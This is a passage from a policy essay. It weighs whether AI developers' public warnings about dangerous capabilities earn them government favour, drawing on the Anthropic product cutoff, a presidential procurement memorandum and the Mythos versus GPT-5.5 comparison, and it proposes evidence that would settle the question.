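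In that last arrangement, however, the resources go from the company to the state. Officials also did not treat Anthropic as too important to fail in June. The company had just filed confidentially for a stock market listing, and investors valued it at $965 billion, but the government cut off its best products with about 90 minutes' notice. In his memorandum, Trump complains of "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and tells agencies to buy from several. A government that follows this policy may come to see frontier AI as essential to the country, but it is trying to avoid depending on any one developer.

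The reply also creates a problem for the critics, because if contracts and bans both show that warnings attract patronage, no government action could count against their argument. They can avoid this by saying in advance what a company should gain overall. So far Anthropic seems to have lost more than it gained, since a $200 million agreement and some help with security do not make up for billions of dollars in lost business. The industry as a whole has done better. It received the memorandum's support and escaped compulsory licensing, and most companies never had a product taken off the market.

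### Evidence that would separate the readings

The government's internal records on Mythos would be the most useful evidence. If agencies asked for the model after reading Anthropic's announcement and before anyone had tried it, the warning itself helped persuade them. If they asked only after their own experts or the early users had reported on it, the model's performance probably convinced them. Lawsuits can make such records public, as Anthropic's suit did with Michael's memorandum.

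Another way to see whether warnings matter is to compare models of similar ability when one developer warns loudly and another does not. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came close to this in the spring of 2026. They did about equally well on some hacking tests, but only Anthropic, which made Mythos, held its model back. If officials pursued Mythos much more eagerly than GPT-5.5, that would suggest the warning mattered, though they might also have wanted Mythos because it was better at writing exploits or because they couldn't simply buy it.

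No one can be sure whether a developer has become too important to fail until one gets into serious trouble. A rescue, a government guarantee or a forced merger with a stronger company would support the critics' view, especially if officials had not saved a similarly capable developer that gave fewer warnings.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that executives who discover a dangerous ability will now "think twice" about telling the administration. A company that had been warning to win favours would have good reason to stop after losing its products for 18 days. Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI took their cryptographic discoveries to the government before they told the public in December. They may have thought that hiding the discoveries would have worse consequences. Either way, they had little reason by then to expect a frightening result to help their business.
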